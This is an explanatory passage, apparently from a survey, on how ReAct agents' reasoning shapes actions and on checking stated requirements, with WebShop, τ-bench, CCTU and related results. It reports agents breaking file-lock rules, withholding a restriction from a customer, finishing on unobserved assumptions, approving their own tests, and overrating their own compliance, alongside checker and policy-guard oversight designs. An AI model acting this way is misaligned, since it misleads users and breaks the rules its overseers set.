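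An old thought can mislead the model when conditions change. In one test, the context contained a correct note that a file was unlocked, and then the program announced that the file's lock had flipped. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, but in only 10 when the old notes were removed. Fresh reasoning made the model more responsive to the announcement, but it still moved the locked file in 21 of 75 cases, all involving a file whose lock had also flipped earlier. A plan written at the start would have the same problem with outdated information, so the thoughts-first result from ALFWorld does not carry over to environments that change.

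Mouseli and Moayedi also ran a stricter version of the placebo test. They took 400 saved situations per model and changed only the text just before the command. The table gives the percentage of attempted moves and deletions that broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Dots, as many as the model's reasoning had tokens | 46.6 | 39.6 |
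| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1 | 40.0 |
| A correct table of all files and locks | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The content of the thought matters here, since meaningless text of the same length has almost no effect. More surprisingly, the models often moved a file that was listed as locked in a table placed directly before the command. Listing the state was not enough to make them follow the rule. The reasoning seems to have helped partly by connecting the state to what the task allowed.

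The models also tended to follow a thought even when it contradicted the record. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the original reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning from the other history. So a mistaken thought can directly cause a model to break a rule even when the context contains the correct information. The study used a small artificial task and two models from one developer, but few others separate the effects of the reasoning and the history so carefully.

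### Keeping old thoughts

Other studies report larger benefits from keeping earlier thoughts in the context. *DeepTool* found that keeping them improved results on all seven benchmarks, which agrees with MiniMax's findings for its own models. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of about 2 to 5% for reasoning models on multi-turn BFCL tasks. But *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that much of the old reasoning is redundant. Deleting all the old reasoning cut the agent's input by 63.6%.

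Task length may explain part of the disagreement. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the episodes to sixteen turns, keeping the full reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Their agents could still see every earlier event. Old thoughts are probably more useful when a harness shortens or deletes old observations, because a thought may then be the only remaining record of a fact.

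### How newer agents use thoughts

Some newer models vary how much they think from step to step. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had eight reasoning models play simple video games without telling them the rules. The models saw coloured objects on a grid and had to find out what each one did. DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful, solved 65% of the levels with its reasoning switched on, compared with 75% for human players.

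In one run that Botos and colleagues examined closely, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote long thoughts at the start of an attempt and when it encountered something new, and short ones during routine moves. Yao and colleagues had written similarly sparse thoughts into their examples by hand, but DeepSeek V3.2 adjusted the amount by itself.

Thoughts do not help every newer agent. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that an Act-only agent beat ReAct on ScienceWorld and WebShop but had a lower success rate on two other benchmarks. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use under complex constraints, found that most models improved with thinking switched on, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did not.

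### When thinking makes an agent worse

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, gave customer-service agents a "think" tool that only records a private note, and required them to use it before every step. On the shop tasks of τ-bench, this lowered the success rate of four of the five models by 4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5's rate fell from 74.8% to 69.6%, and only GPT-OSS-120B improved. Results on the airline tasks varied more, with GPT-4.1 gaining 8 points and GPT-5 losing almost 9.

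Li and colleagues trace part of the harm to information that agents left in their private notes. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The agent without the tool explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with the tool wrote a note about the request but never told the customer about this restriction, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. When they added the missing information to failed conversations, the agent's next change to the records was correct more often than when they only made its reply longer. Prompting agents to share such information also reduced the harm from forced thinking.

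A thought can also make a check seem unnecessary, so that the agent skips an action that would have returned the fact it was missing. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that decided an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it. Another agent did a calculation in its thoughts and got it wrong, although it had a tool for running code and used that tool correctly when thinking was off. In *CCTU*, the model Seed-2.0-Pro received an explicit message telling it to call certain tools, but it reasoned that it had already called one of them and did not call it again.

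The effect of thinking also depends on the kind of task. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in simulated physical environments. Thinking before each action improved perception and planning but lowered success in navigation and in lining things up precisely. *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive visual puzzles, found that a higher reasoning level helped only some of the four models tested at every level. In a comparison of ten models, the stronger ones concentrated their thinking on the harder puzzles without thinking more overall, while the weaker ones thought almost as long about easy puzzles as about hard ones.

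### Which findings apply to current models

The 2022 results are a poor guide to how much thoughts help a current agent, because PaLM-540B is out of service and the effect has since ranged from a large gain to a loss. The idea behind them is a better guide. What a model writes before an action can change the action, and reasoning after a new observation helps when that observation changes what the agent should do. When little changes and the agent can foresee most of the steps, a plan at the start may work as well. Requiring a thought before every step is harder to justify, particularly if the model already decides when to reason.

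The claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters does not hold. Claude 3 Opus was already an exception, and the filler and swapping tests directly contradict the claim for the two Qwen models.

An agent whose prompt contains no examples cannot depend on similar ones in the same way, but its training still shaped its habits. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a small model on a larger model's trajectories on websites. The small model succeeded in 41.5% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, when the training data included the larger model's full reasoning, and in 33.6% when the data contained only the actions. When the larger model had a bigger thinking budget, the small model succeeded in only 24.4%, probably because the larger model then wrote down less of its reasoning and more of a summary, which gave the small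 model less to learn from.

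## How the loop checks a stated requirement

A ReAct agent checks a stated requirement by comparing what the task asks for with what the agent has found.

### The four steps of a check

A complete check has four steps:

1. The model picks a condition out of the prompt.
2. The agent obtains an observation that bears on the condition.
3. The model judges whether the observation satisfies the condition.
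4. The model uses this verdict to decide whether to finish or continue.

For the trip to Vienna, the agent checks the €500 limit by adding up the prices of the train and the hotel. If the total comes to €530, it has to look for something cheaper.

The verdict can also be that the agent doesn't know yet. Suppose it has found a train for €180 but has not looked at hotels. Nothing it has seen breaks the limit, but it can't tell whether the whole trip will stay within it, so it needs another observation. When a task has several conditions, the agent should finish only if it has a positive verdict v on each of them:

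finish only if v₁ = v₂ = … = vₙ = "met"

The ReAct program has no rule or separate module for checking requirements. An explicit check happens only if the model writes one as a thought, and the model can finish without checking or after checking only some of the requirements.

The model can also meet a requirement without checking it in writing. The request is in its context and affects the probability of every action, so even an Act-only agent asked to buy a red shirt will tend to click on red shirts. But its trajectory then contains no written judgment for a person to inspect.

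In plain ReAct, the model that chooses the actions is also responsible for checking the requirements, but some newer systems add a separate checker. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) describes a reviewer model that evaluates the agent's responses. The reviewer is instructed to check, among other things, whether a response verifies any explicitly stated preconditions before executing an action. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), software intercepts every call that would change a database, and a second agent compares the call with the rules and the conversation so far. If the call is blocked, the first agent receives an error message with advice on how to fix the problem.

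### Why the agent needs no experience of the task

An agent has all the information it needs to check a requirement on its first attempt, without knowing how any earlier purchase turned out. The requirement is in the prompt. The model can interpret it because pretraining, its general training on text, taught it what a nickel finish is and that 149 is more than 140. Observations from the current attempt provide the evidence.

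An agent that learns by trial and error has a harder job, because it gets a score at the end of each attempt and has to work out over many attempts which choices raised it. In the WebShop paper, Yao and colleagues trained one such agent by reinforcement learning, without first showing it any human purchases. It did worse than a simple program that typed the request into the search box and bought the first result. The trained agent also received the text of the request, but it used BERT, a much smaller language model, and had to learn how to act on what it read.

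Comparing a written condition with a visible fact is the only part of a task that the agent can do without experience. The original WebShop agent still had one handwritten example in its prompt, and its model's pretraining data probably included many shop pages and returns policies. Experience may help with other parts of a task, such as choosing search terms.

### What the check depends on

The agent can check a requirement only if it can read the evidence. PaLM-540B, the model in the original experiments, takes only text as input, but WebShop products also have photographs. If a photograph is the only evidence of a nightstand's nickel finish, a text-only agent can't check the finish and has to guess.

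The agent also needs a suitable tool, and the model has to be able to operate it. In *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three agent frameworks with eight models on 50 tasks analysing biological data from individual cells. ReAct with xAI's Grok3-beta had the highest total score of all the combinations. ReAct with DeepSeek-V3 failed completely, because the model could not call the tools properly and the agent, with no observations to base its judgement on, wrongly concluded that the task was over.

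Finally, the model has to be able to judge the condition. "Tasteful" leaves much more room for disagreement than "under $140". Benchmarks mostly contain clear-cut conditions like the price limit, because a program has to score the results. For example, the people who wrote the WebShop requests started from a real product and a list of its attributes and options. Success rates on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well agents judge vaguer requests.

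In WebShop, the agent also has to check the requirements before it clicks "Buy Now", because that click ends the task and the agent can't correct a wrong colour afterward.

### A nightstand for less than $140

The ReAct paper introduces WebShop by quoting a request for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish, priced under $140. The invented example below shows how an agent could handle this request. Nightstand A almost meets it, and nightstand B fully meets it.

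| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the main features | search[nightstand drawers nickel] | A: two-drawer nightstand, $119. B: modern nightstand with drawers, $129 |
| 2 | Both have drawers and cost less than $140, but I can't see the finish, so open A | click[A] | Colours: black, walnut |
| 3 | A does not come in nickel, so go back | click[Prev] | The list of results |
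| 4 | Check the finish of B | click[B] | Colours: modern-nickel-white, black |
| 5 | B has drawers, comes in nickel and costs $129, so it meets all three conditions | click[modern-nickel-white] | The shop selects this colour |
| 6 | | click[Buy Now] | The task ends |

In step 2, the agent has two positive verdicts and one unknown, so it opens a page to find the missing fact. In step 3, it returns to the results because one verdict is negative, even though A meets two of the three conditions. Step 5 requires some interpretation because the shop's label is "modern-nickel-white" and the request only mentions nickel.

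WebShop scores a purchase by multiplying the share of requested conditions it meets by a type match of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The type match depends on how well the product's title and category match those of the product the request was based on.

Suppose the scoring program stores the drawers as an attribute and the nickel finish as an option. An agent that buys nightstand A then scores

score = 1 × (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2/3

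This is about 67 points out of 100, but the attempt counts as a failure. Nightstand B in nickel scores 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1, which is a success. If the agent finds B but doesn't select the colour, it scores 2/3 again. The formula also doesn't quite match the wording of the request, because a nightstand for exactly $140 passes the price test even though it isn't "lower than $140".

The agent can't see the score or the stored attributes while it shops. The site lets it buy either nightstand A or nightstand B, so no error message would reveal the mistake.

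### Two attempts at buying banana chips

The ReAct paper reproduces two agents' attempts at another request, for a sixteen-pack of freeze-dried banana chips in apple cinnamon flavour for less than $50. Both agents searched for nearly the whole phrase and got the same results. The first result was a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85.

The Act-only agent opened this product and bought it at once, scoring 0.125. The ReAct agent wrote a thought that compared the first three results with the request and noted a mismatch for each. It opened the third, a bag of banana crisps, apparently because it was the closest match. The product page offered an apple cinnamon flavour and a pack of 16, with a listed price of $12.99. The agent selected both and bought the product, earning the full score.

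The successful attempt still contains a faulty check. Just before selecting the options, the agent wrote that the product came in a "pack of 6" and seemed good to buy, although the request was for sixteen. It then clicked on the pack of 16. Neither of its thoughts mentioned the price limit. The agent met every requirement even though its written checks covered only some of them and got one wrong, so a high success rate does not prove that an agent checks carefully.

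### Results on WebShop

The table shows results that Yao and colleagues reported in 2022 for 500 requests. The results for the two trained agents and for humans come from the WebShop paper.

| Method | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| The same, with added reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
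| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

ReAct did better than agents trained on far more WebShop examples, but it also used a much larger model, PaLM-540B. The comparison with Act-only, which used the same model, is cleaner. Yao and colleagues report that ReAct was more likely than Act-only to identify relevant products and options, because its thoughts connected the messy text of the shop pages to the request.

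The gap between score and success rate shows how common near misses were. A successful attempt scores 100, so failed attempts scored an average of about 46 for Act-only ((62.3 − 30.1) ÷ 0.699) and about 44 for ReAct ((66.6 − 40.0) ÷ 0.600). The thoughts made complete matches more common, but the remaining failures were no closer to a match.

The "experts" were the best 7 of 13 crowd workers the WebShop researchers had trained, and Yao and colleagues note that lapses in patience lowered some workers' scores. The experts still gathered more evidence, taking 11.3 steps on average, compared with 4.5 for the agent trained with reinforcement learning. When one request called for a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 inches square, in a particular design, the expert took 17 actions to look at several products, read their descriptions and return to the first one. The trained agent searched, opened a product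 and bought it, and scored 0.25.

Another experiment in the WebShop paper suggests that judging products was harder than finding them. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that had access to the hidden scoring rule. It typed each request into the search box, tried every combination of options for every result, and bought whatever scored highest. It succeeded on 85.4% of requests, whereas buying the first result succeeded on 9.6%. So for most requests, a fully matching product was in the search results. The program needed hundreds or thousands of steps per request, so no real agent could work like this.

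More recent WebShop scores for ReAct depend heavily on the model. *AdaMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ReAct without memory of earlier attempts as a baseline. It scored 71.4 with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on WebShop by reinforcement learning, and 18.2 with Gemma-3-27b, a larger Google model without that training. These are average scores, not success rates. The Qwen model had already gained experience of WebShop in training, so its score isn't evidence that an agent can shop well without experience. The Gemma score shows that a model can have every condition in its context and still shop badly, whether because it judges products poorly or because it has trouble operating the site.

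### Rules in a written policy

The same kind of check applies to rules about how an agent must behave. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this with customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has a written policy in its prompt, talks to a customer played by a language model, and uses tools to look up and change records.

In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids such changes, so the agent has to find this rule, look up the reservation, see that the ticket is basic economy, and refuse. It can then offer to cancel the flight and book a new one. Here the agent uses the check to decide whether it may take an action, not just whether it can finish.

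The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, the exchange tool returns an error if an agent tries to exchange an order that has not arrived yet. Other rules exist only in the text. The number of free bags depends on the passenger's membership level and cabin, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, so a thought that applies the baggage rule may be the only thing that prevents a wrong charge.

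The score for a task is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first score is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. To make this possible, Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until each task had only one correct outcome. They point out that an agent can still earn full marks while breaking a rule, for instance by returning an item without first asking the customer to confirm. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) raises the same problem for τ³-bench, a later version with 164 shop and airline tasks. The built-in checks do not establish that an agent followed every applicable policy, so the paper's researchers labelled the violations themselves.

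In these tests, Yao and colleagues compared text-based ReAct with an Act-only agent and found that the thoughts consistently helped. The ReAct prompt described the format of a thought and an action, but these agents had to check rules without a worked example, whereas the WebShop agent had one. With the best models of the time, structured tool calls did better than either text format.

The agents were not consistent. Yao and colleagues measured this with a quantity called pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If c out of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

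pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. GPT-4o with structured calls succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success each time, pass^8 would be only about 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. A model that picks each check for itself can make the right one in one attempt and omit it in the next.

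### Taking the policy away

If an agent follows a rule because it has read the rule, it should fail more often when the text is removed. Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the policy from the prompt and keeping the tasks and scoring the same, so the requirements still applied but were no longer stated. The table shows the success rates in percent for agents with structured tool calls.

| Model | Shop, with policy | Shop, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
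|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.8 | 33.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 10.8 | 9.6 |

Without the rules, GPT-4o lost two thirds of its successes on the airline tasks but few on the shop tasks. Yao and colleagues explain that the shop's policy is close to common sense, so a model can often comply without reading it. The airline is invented, so a model can't know from general knowledge how many free bags each type of member gets. GPT-3.5 lost little on the airline tasks because it could hardly apply the rules even when it had them.

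The test slightly overstates the effect of the rules, because removing the policy also removes practical guidance on the databases and the procedures for each task. Still, the difference between shop and airline is what one would expect if the policy states conditions that the model could not have guessed.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports a similar test that added policies to an agent called CUGA, running on GPT-OSS-120B. The agent attempted 26 tasks three times each. It completed 46.2% with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. One policy told the agent which questions were outside its scope, and the agent then correctly declined them. Without that policy, it had tried to answer them by asking for irrelevant identifiers or calling unrelated tools. Some of the improvement came from practical advice, such as warnings about unreliable tools, rather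 than from rules. CUGA also had more help than a plain ReAct agent, because software selected the relevant policies and inserted them during the task.

Training a model on a policy does not necessarily make it succeed more often than putting the policy in its prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) compared the two with Qwen-3-32B on a version of τ-bench in which the agent receives the whole request at once. The model succeeded in 26.96% of tasks with the policy in its prompt, and in 23.48% without it after fine-tuning on 282 of its own successful trajectories. A longer training method, which also used study material generated from the policy, reached 28.70% and shortened the input by about a third. If the test used the 115 shop tasks, these rates correspond to 31, 27 and 33 successes, so the differences could easily be chance. Training may still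 be worthwhile because it saves tokens.

The benchmark's newer versions also make it easier to see whether an agent both refuses requests and acts on them when the rules require it. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task in τ²-bench requires the agent either to refuse a request or to carry out a change correctly. *PolicyGuard* counts 24 airline tasks that require a refusal and 26 that require a change. An agent that refused everything might look careful on the first group but would fail the second.

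### A tool for stopping to think

In March 2025, Anthropic published a post about a "think" tool that lets its Claude models reason between tool calls, for example to check a planned action against a policy. Willison (2025) reproduces the tool's definition in *The "think" tool*. The definition shows that the tool only adds a note to the log, like the tool that Li and colleagues tested, so each call is a ReAct thought in the form of a tool call.

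Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the airline tasks, the success rate was 37.0% without the tool and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about customer requests. On the shop tasks, the tool raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2% without any special prompt. Anthropic also tried extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it responds. On the airline tasks, extended thinking did about as well as the tool without the special prompt, and both did clearly worse than the tool with the prompt.

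The pattern resembles the one from the test without policies, since help with checking made the biggest difference where the rules were complicated. But the 20-point gain on the airline tasks cannot be attributed to the tool alone, because the special prompt also showed the model what a good check looks like, and Anthropic did not test that prompt without the tool. Anthropic recommends that people writing such prompts include examples from the domain that show how to break instructions into steps and check whether the agent has all the information it needs.

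The benefit also depends on the model. Yao and colleagues tried a similar function in 2024 and found no improvement, which they suggested might be because most models had no training in using one. How an agent uses the tool may matter too. Li and colleagues forced its use at every step and saw mostly worse results on the shop tasks, whereas Anthropic made it optional for Claude. Anthropic has since added a note to its post recommending extended thinking over a separate tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved.

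## Why stated requirements are still missed

An agent can miss a requirement even when it stays in the prompt throughout the task. The model may never pick the requirement out of the text, or may lose track of it during a long task. It may also rely on a fact it has not observed, approve work that is wrong, or reach the right verdict and then act against it. The more requirements a task has, the more chances the agent has to make one of these mistakes.

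### The arithmetic of many requirements

Suppose an agent meets each requirement with probability p, and the outcomes are independent. It then meets all n of them with probability

P(all n met) = pⁿ

If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it meets all four requirements of a short task 81% of the time, but all ten requirements of a longer one only 60% of the time. To meet all ten in 90% of attempts, it would need about a 99% chance of meeting each one.

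Researchers have mostly measured this effect on written answers, without tools. IFEval (2023) attached up to three conditions, such as a word count, to each request, and the best models now score close to 100% on it. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave ten models, mostly from 2024, the same writing tasks with one to ten instructions. Every model followed all the instructions less often as their number grew. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes another experiment from 2025, with up to 500 rules about keywords to include. The strongest models' performance stayed steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply.

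Newer models have the same problem. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on prompts with 1 to 12 conditions. A typical prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using no word longer than eight letters and including three given words. A program checks every condition. GPT-5.5 did best, but when given seven conditions it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three conditions or fewer.

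The probability p was not constant either. As the list grew, the models met a smaller share of the individual conditions:

share met with k conditions ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

For eight conditions, this gives about a 41% chance of meeting each one. The models met all eight 5.7% of the time, compared with the 0.08% expected if every model had that same chance on every condition and failures were independent.

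Part of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models and conditions. Suppose one agent meets each of two requirements 90% of the time and another meets each 10% of the time. Their average is 50%, and squaring it predicts that they meet both requirements 25% of the time, but the true average is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 41%. Shared causes also contribute, because an essay with the wrong number of sentences fails every condition that depends on the sentence count, so failures tend to occur together. Vasileva found that this tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of conditions. The formula therefore works better for one model facing similar requirements than for a mixed average.

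An agent can miss stated requirements because they conflict with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that pairs of instructions were harder to follow together when they came from longer lists. Its example is a response with limits on its total word count, its sentence count and the length of each sentence, where any two limits are easier to meet than all three. An agent booking a trip to Vienna has a similar problem if the only train cheap enough for a €500 limit leaves on the wrong day.

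### Conditions on form and on meaning

Few agents have to avoid the letter "e", so these low scores may not carry over to ordinary tasks. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on strict conditions about form and looser ones about meaning, such as staying in character as a tour guide. Users state the conditions at different points in a conversation, and the final response has to meet all of them. To exclude impossible tasks, the paper kept only those that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries.

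The models passed 33.4% of tasks with one condition on form, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. They met 90.6% of the individual conditions on meaning, but those tasks had an average of 6.8 conditions each, and individual models fully passed between 53.0% and 76.5% of the tasks. A price limit or a destination is probably closer to a condition on meaning than to a rule about letters. The scores for meaning are less exact, though, because they come from judge models, and changing the judge moved a model's score by about 7 points on average.

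Reasoning before answering helps. On the conditions about form, it raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5 27B passed from 22.3% to 37.6%, while the Qwen3.5 models' average response grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Vasileva found no benefit from asking models to write a plan first. Models handled one or two more conditions when they could correct a finished answer or try five times.

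### Limits on how an agent uses its tools

*CCTU*, which appeared in March 2026, tests agents rather than written answers. Its 200 tasks have an average of seven types of constraint each. A task may limit the number of tool calls, require the agent to call one tool before another, or set the length and format of the final answer. After every step, a program checks the constraints and describes any violation to the model, which can then correct it.

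Nine models attempted each task three times. The highest success rate without any violation was 18.17%, by GPT-5.2. When corrected violations also count as successes, the highest was 34.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Both scores predate the current generation of models. Success also required a correct answer to every part of the question, so some failures are unrelated to the constraints.

Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of its attempts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of seven constraints, and these chances were independent, it would complete about 70% of its attempts without a violation. The models completed fewer than half of theirs without one, which under the same assumptions corresponds to a chance of less than 91% per constraint.

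The most common violations involved limits on tool calls and the required content of the final answer. *CCTU* suggests that models may break the tool-call limits because training rewards them for completing a task eventually, however many tries they need. Content violations often happened when a model summarised its tools' results and left out something the request explicitly asked for.

### Requirements that the agent overlooks or misreads

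The ReAct agent that bought the banana chips met the price limit without mentioning it in its thoughts, but overlooked requirements do more damage in long tasks. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents recreate 50 Python projects from a requirements document alone. Ten of these projects had 546 requirements in total. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge model marked each requirement as implemented or not, and it agreed with human experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. The best setup implemented 53.5% of the requirements.

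Zeng and colleagues then traced 1,000 unmet requirements to their causes. A model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

| Cause | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| The agent misread or oversimplified it | 22.2% |
| It depended on another feature that did not work | 21.0% |
| The agent handled only the main case | 12.5% |
| The agent did not check its work well enough | 5.7% |
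| An early design decision ruled it out | 5.6% |
| The programming was too difficult | 3.2% |
| The agent lost track of information or planned work | 1.9% |

Half of the failures began when the agent overlooked or misread its instructions, and very few began because the programming was difficult. In the 21% that depended on another feature, the requirements did not fail independently.

However, the sample mixes three setups, and many of the omissions seem to come from one in which a designer agent wrote a design document before a developer agent began work. The developer also had the original requirements, but Zeng and colleagues think it treated the design as authoritative and copied its mistakes into the program. This setup accounts for about 42% of the unmet requirements with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an agent working alone may overlook fewer than the table suggests. The table also gives each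 failure only one cause. Better checking could have helped with more than 5.7% of the failures, because an agent that compared its finished program with the original requirements line by line would notice many missing features.

One proposed remedy is to make the model write out the problem before solving it. Kumar and Rana do this with two prompts in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025). The first asks the model to list the things involved, what can change, the possible actions with their preconditions, and the constraints, without suggesting a solution. The second asks for a plan based only on this list. On tasks such as scheduling medication, they rated constraint violations as "low" with their method, "medium-low" with ReAct and "medium" with chain-of-thought prompting. They chose the examples and rated the results themselves, so this is weak evidence that the method helps.

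The method takes an extra round of writing and adds a risk. If the plan may use only the list, any requirement missing from the list is lost. The results for the design document suggest that this risk is serious. Adding the designer and a separate tester to a single agent lowered the share of implemented requirements from 43.0% to 32.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 48.5% to 22.6% with Flash. It seems safer to use a list as an aid and have the agent do its final check against the original text.

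### Requirements that get lost along the way

Models do not seem to forget requirements quickly. In conversations of four to ten turns, Xu and colleagues found that models met the earliest conditions as often as the most recent ones. They cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over conversations of 50 turns, especially when users kept adding constraints.

An agent can remember the wording of a requirement but lose track of it while working on a smaller problem. Zeng and colleagues think this happened to their single agent, which wrote its first test at about step 12 and then alternated between writing code and fixing errors. They suggest that it focused on the latest error and neglected the rest of the document. In another setup, a developer agent finished the code before a tester agent began checking it, so the first test came at about step 28.

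Dividing the work this way raised the share of implemented requirements from 43.0% to 53.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and raised the cost per project from $6.48 to $7.05. With Flash the share fell from 48.5% to 45.5%, so the division doesn't help every model. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of testing later from the benefit of having a second agent read the requirements.

Whether a model follows a requirement can also depend on the requirement's position. *SWE-IF* (2025) gave models several instructions about how to write code. The models followed the first instruction best when all of them arrived together, and the last one best when they arrived one at a time, as edits to existing code.

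### Evidence that the agent assumes

An agent can easily write a thought that assumes a fact it has not observed. In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often ReAct agents finish without enough evidence. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require research and reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.7 read each trajectory without seeing the correct answer. The trajectory fully supported the final answer in 61.3% of attempts when the agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and in 36.7% when it used Qwen3-Coder-480B.

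One system adds two checks to the ReAct loop. One model proposes actions, as in ReAct. A second model, the critic, can block an action before it runs, and a third, the context manager, decides whether the task is finished. After each action, the context manager rewrites a record of what the observations have established. It leaves out the acting model's unverified reasoning, which should keep assumptions from being treated as evidence.

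For GAIA, this record includes a checklist of the requirements in the question. The context manager may tick a requirement only if it can cite data from the source the question is about. If the question is about what a BBC script contains and the agent has found a fan's transcript, the context manager has to label the transcript as indirect evidence and leave the requirement unticked. The agent can finish only when every requirement has direct evidence.

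Vohra and colleagues also tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs where the score depends on running tests. The table gives success rates and the average cost per attempt.

| Test | Acting model | ReAct | DeReAct | Cost of ReAct | Cost of DeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | $0.02 | $3.67 |
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | $0.57 | $5.08 |
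| GAIA | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | $1.70 | $4.85 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.0% | 44.0% | $0.32 | $2.79 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 54.1% | $3.55 | $5.38 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.9% | 65.6% | $3.94 | $3.94 |

The weakest model gained the most, while the strongest had no measurable gain. Sonnet's gain on GAIA could be due to chance. The agents could take up to 1,000 steps, so a few very long attempts inflate the average costs. A typical GAIA attempt with Qwen cost 35 cents, compared with 1 cent for ReAct.

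With Opus, the share of GAIA attempts with complete evidence still rose from 61.3% to 69.7%. This did not lead to many more correct answers, partly because guesses are sometimes right. A fifth of the ReAct agent's correct answers lacked complete evidence, and a strict check may reject such answers. But the better evidence may be worth the extra cost to a user who has to rely on the result.

The quality of the checker also matters. In the table's results, Opus 4.5 acts as its own context manager. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 took over this role on GAIA, it rejected 96% of Opus's proposed final answers, and the success rate fell to 56.6%, below that of plain ReAct.

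### Wrong work that the agent approves

An agent can collect evidence and still misjudge it, particularly if it designed the test itself. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the agents' programs passed 93% of the tests the agents had written, but only 60% of the tests another agent had adapted from the original projects. An agent that has misread a requirement may write both the program and the test to fit that misreading, so the test passes.

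Models also tend to overestimate how well a text follows its instructions. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to prompts with five instructions. GPT-4o rated 82% of the responses as following all five, but a program that checked the instructions exactly found that only 57% did. Jha and colleagues saw a similar tendency in their agents that diagnose software failures.

In 2023, researchers had models criticise and revise their own answers. Vohra and colleagues cite the 2024 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* for the finding that such correction is unreliable without outside feedback. Models do not always use that feedback successfully. In *CCTU*, the program gave each model feedback identifying the exact constraint it had broken, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 65% of its violations and OpenAI's o3 only 19%. In its thinking mode, Opus sometimes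 changed values that had been correct. The feedback still helped. Without thinking, Opus completed 15.5% of tasks with no violations, and 34.5% when tasks with corrected violations were also counted.

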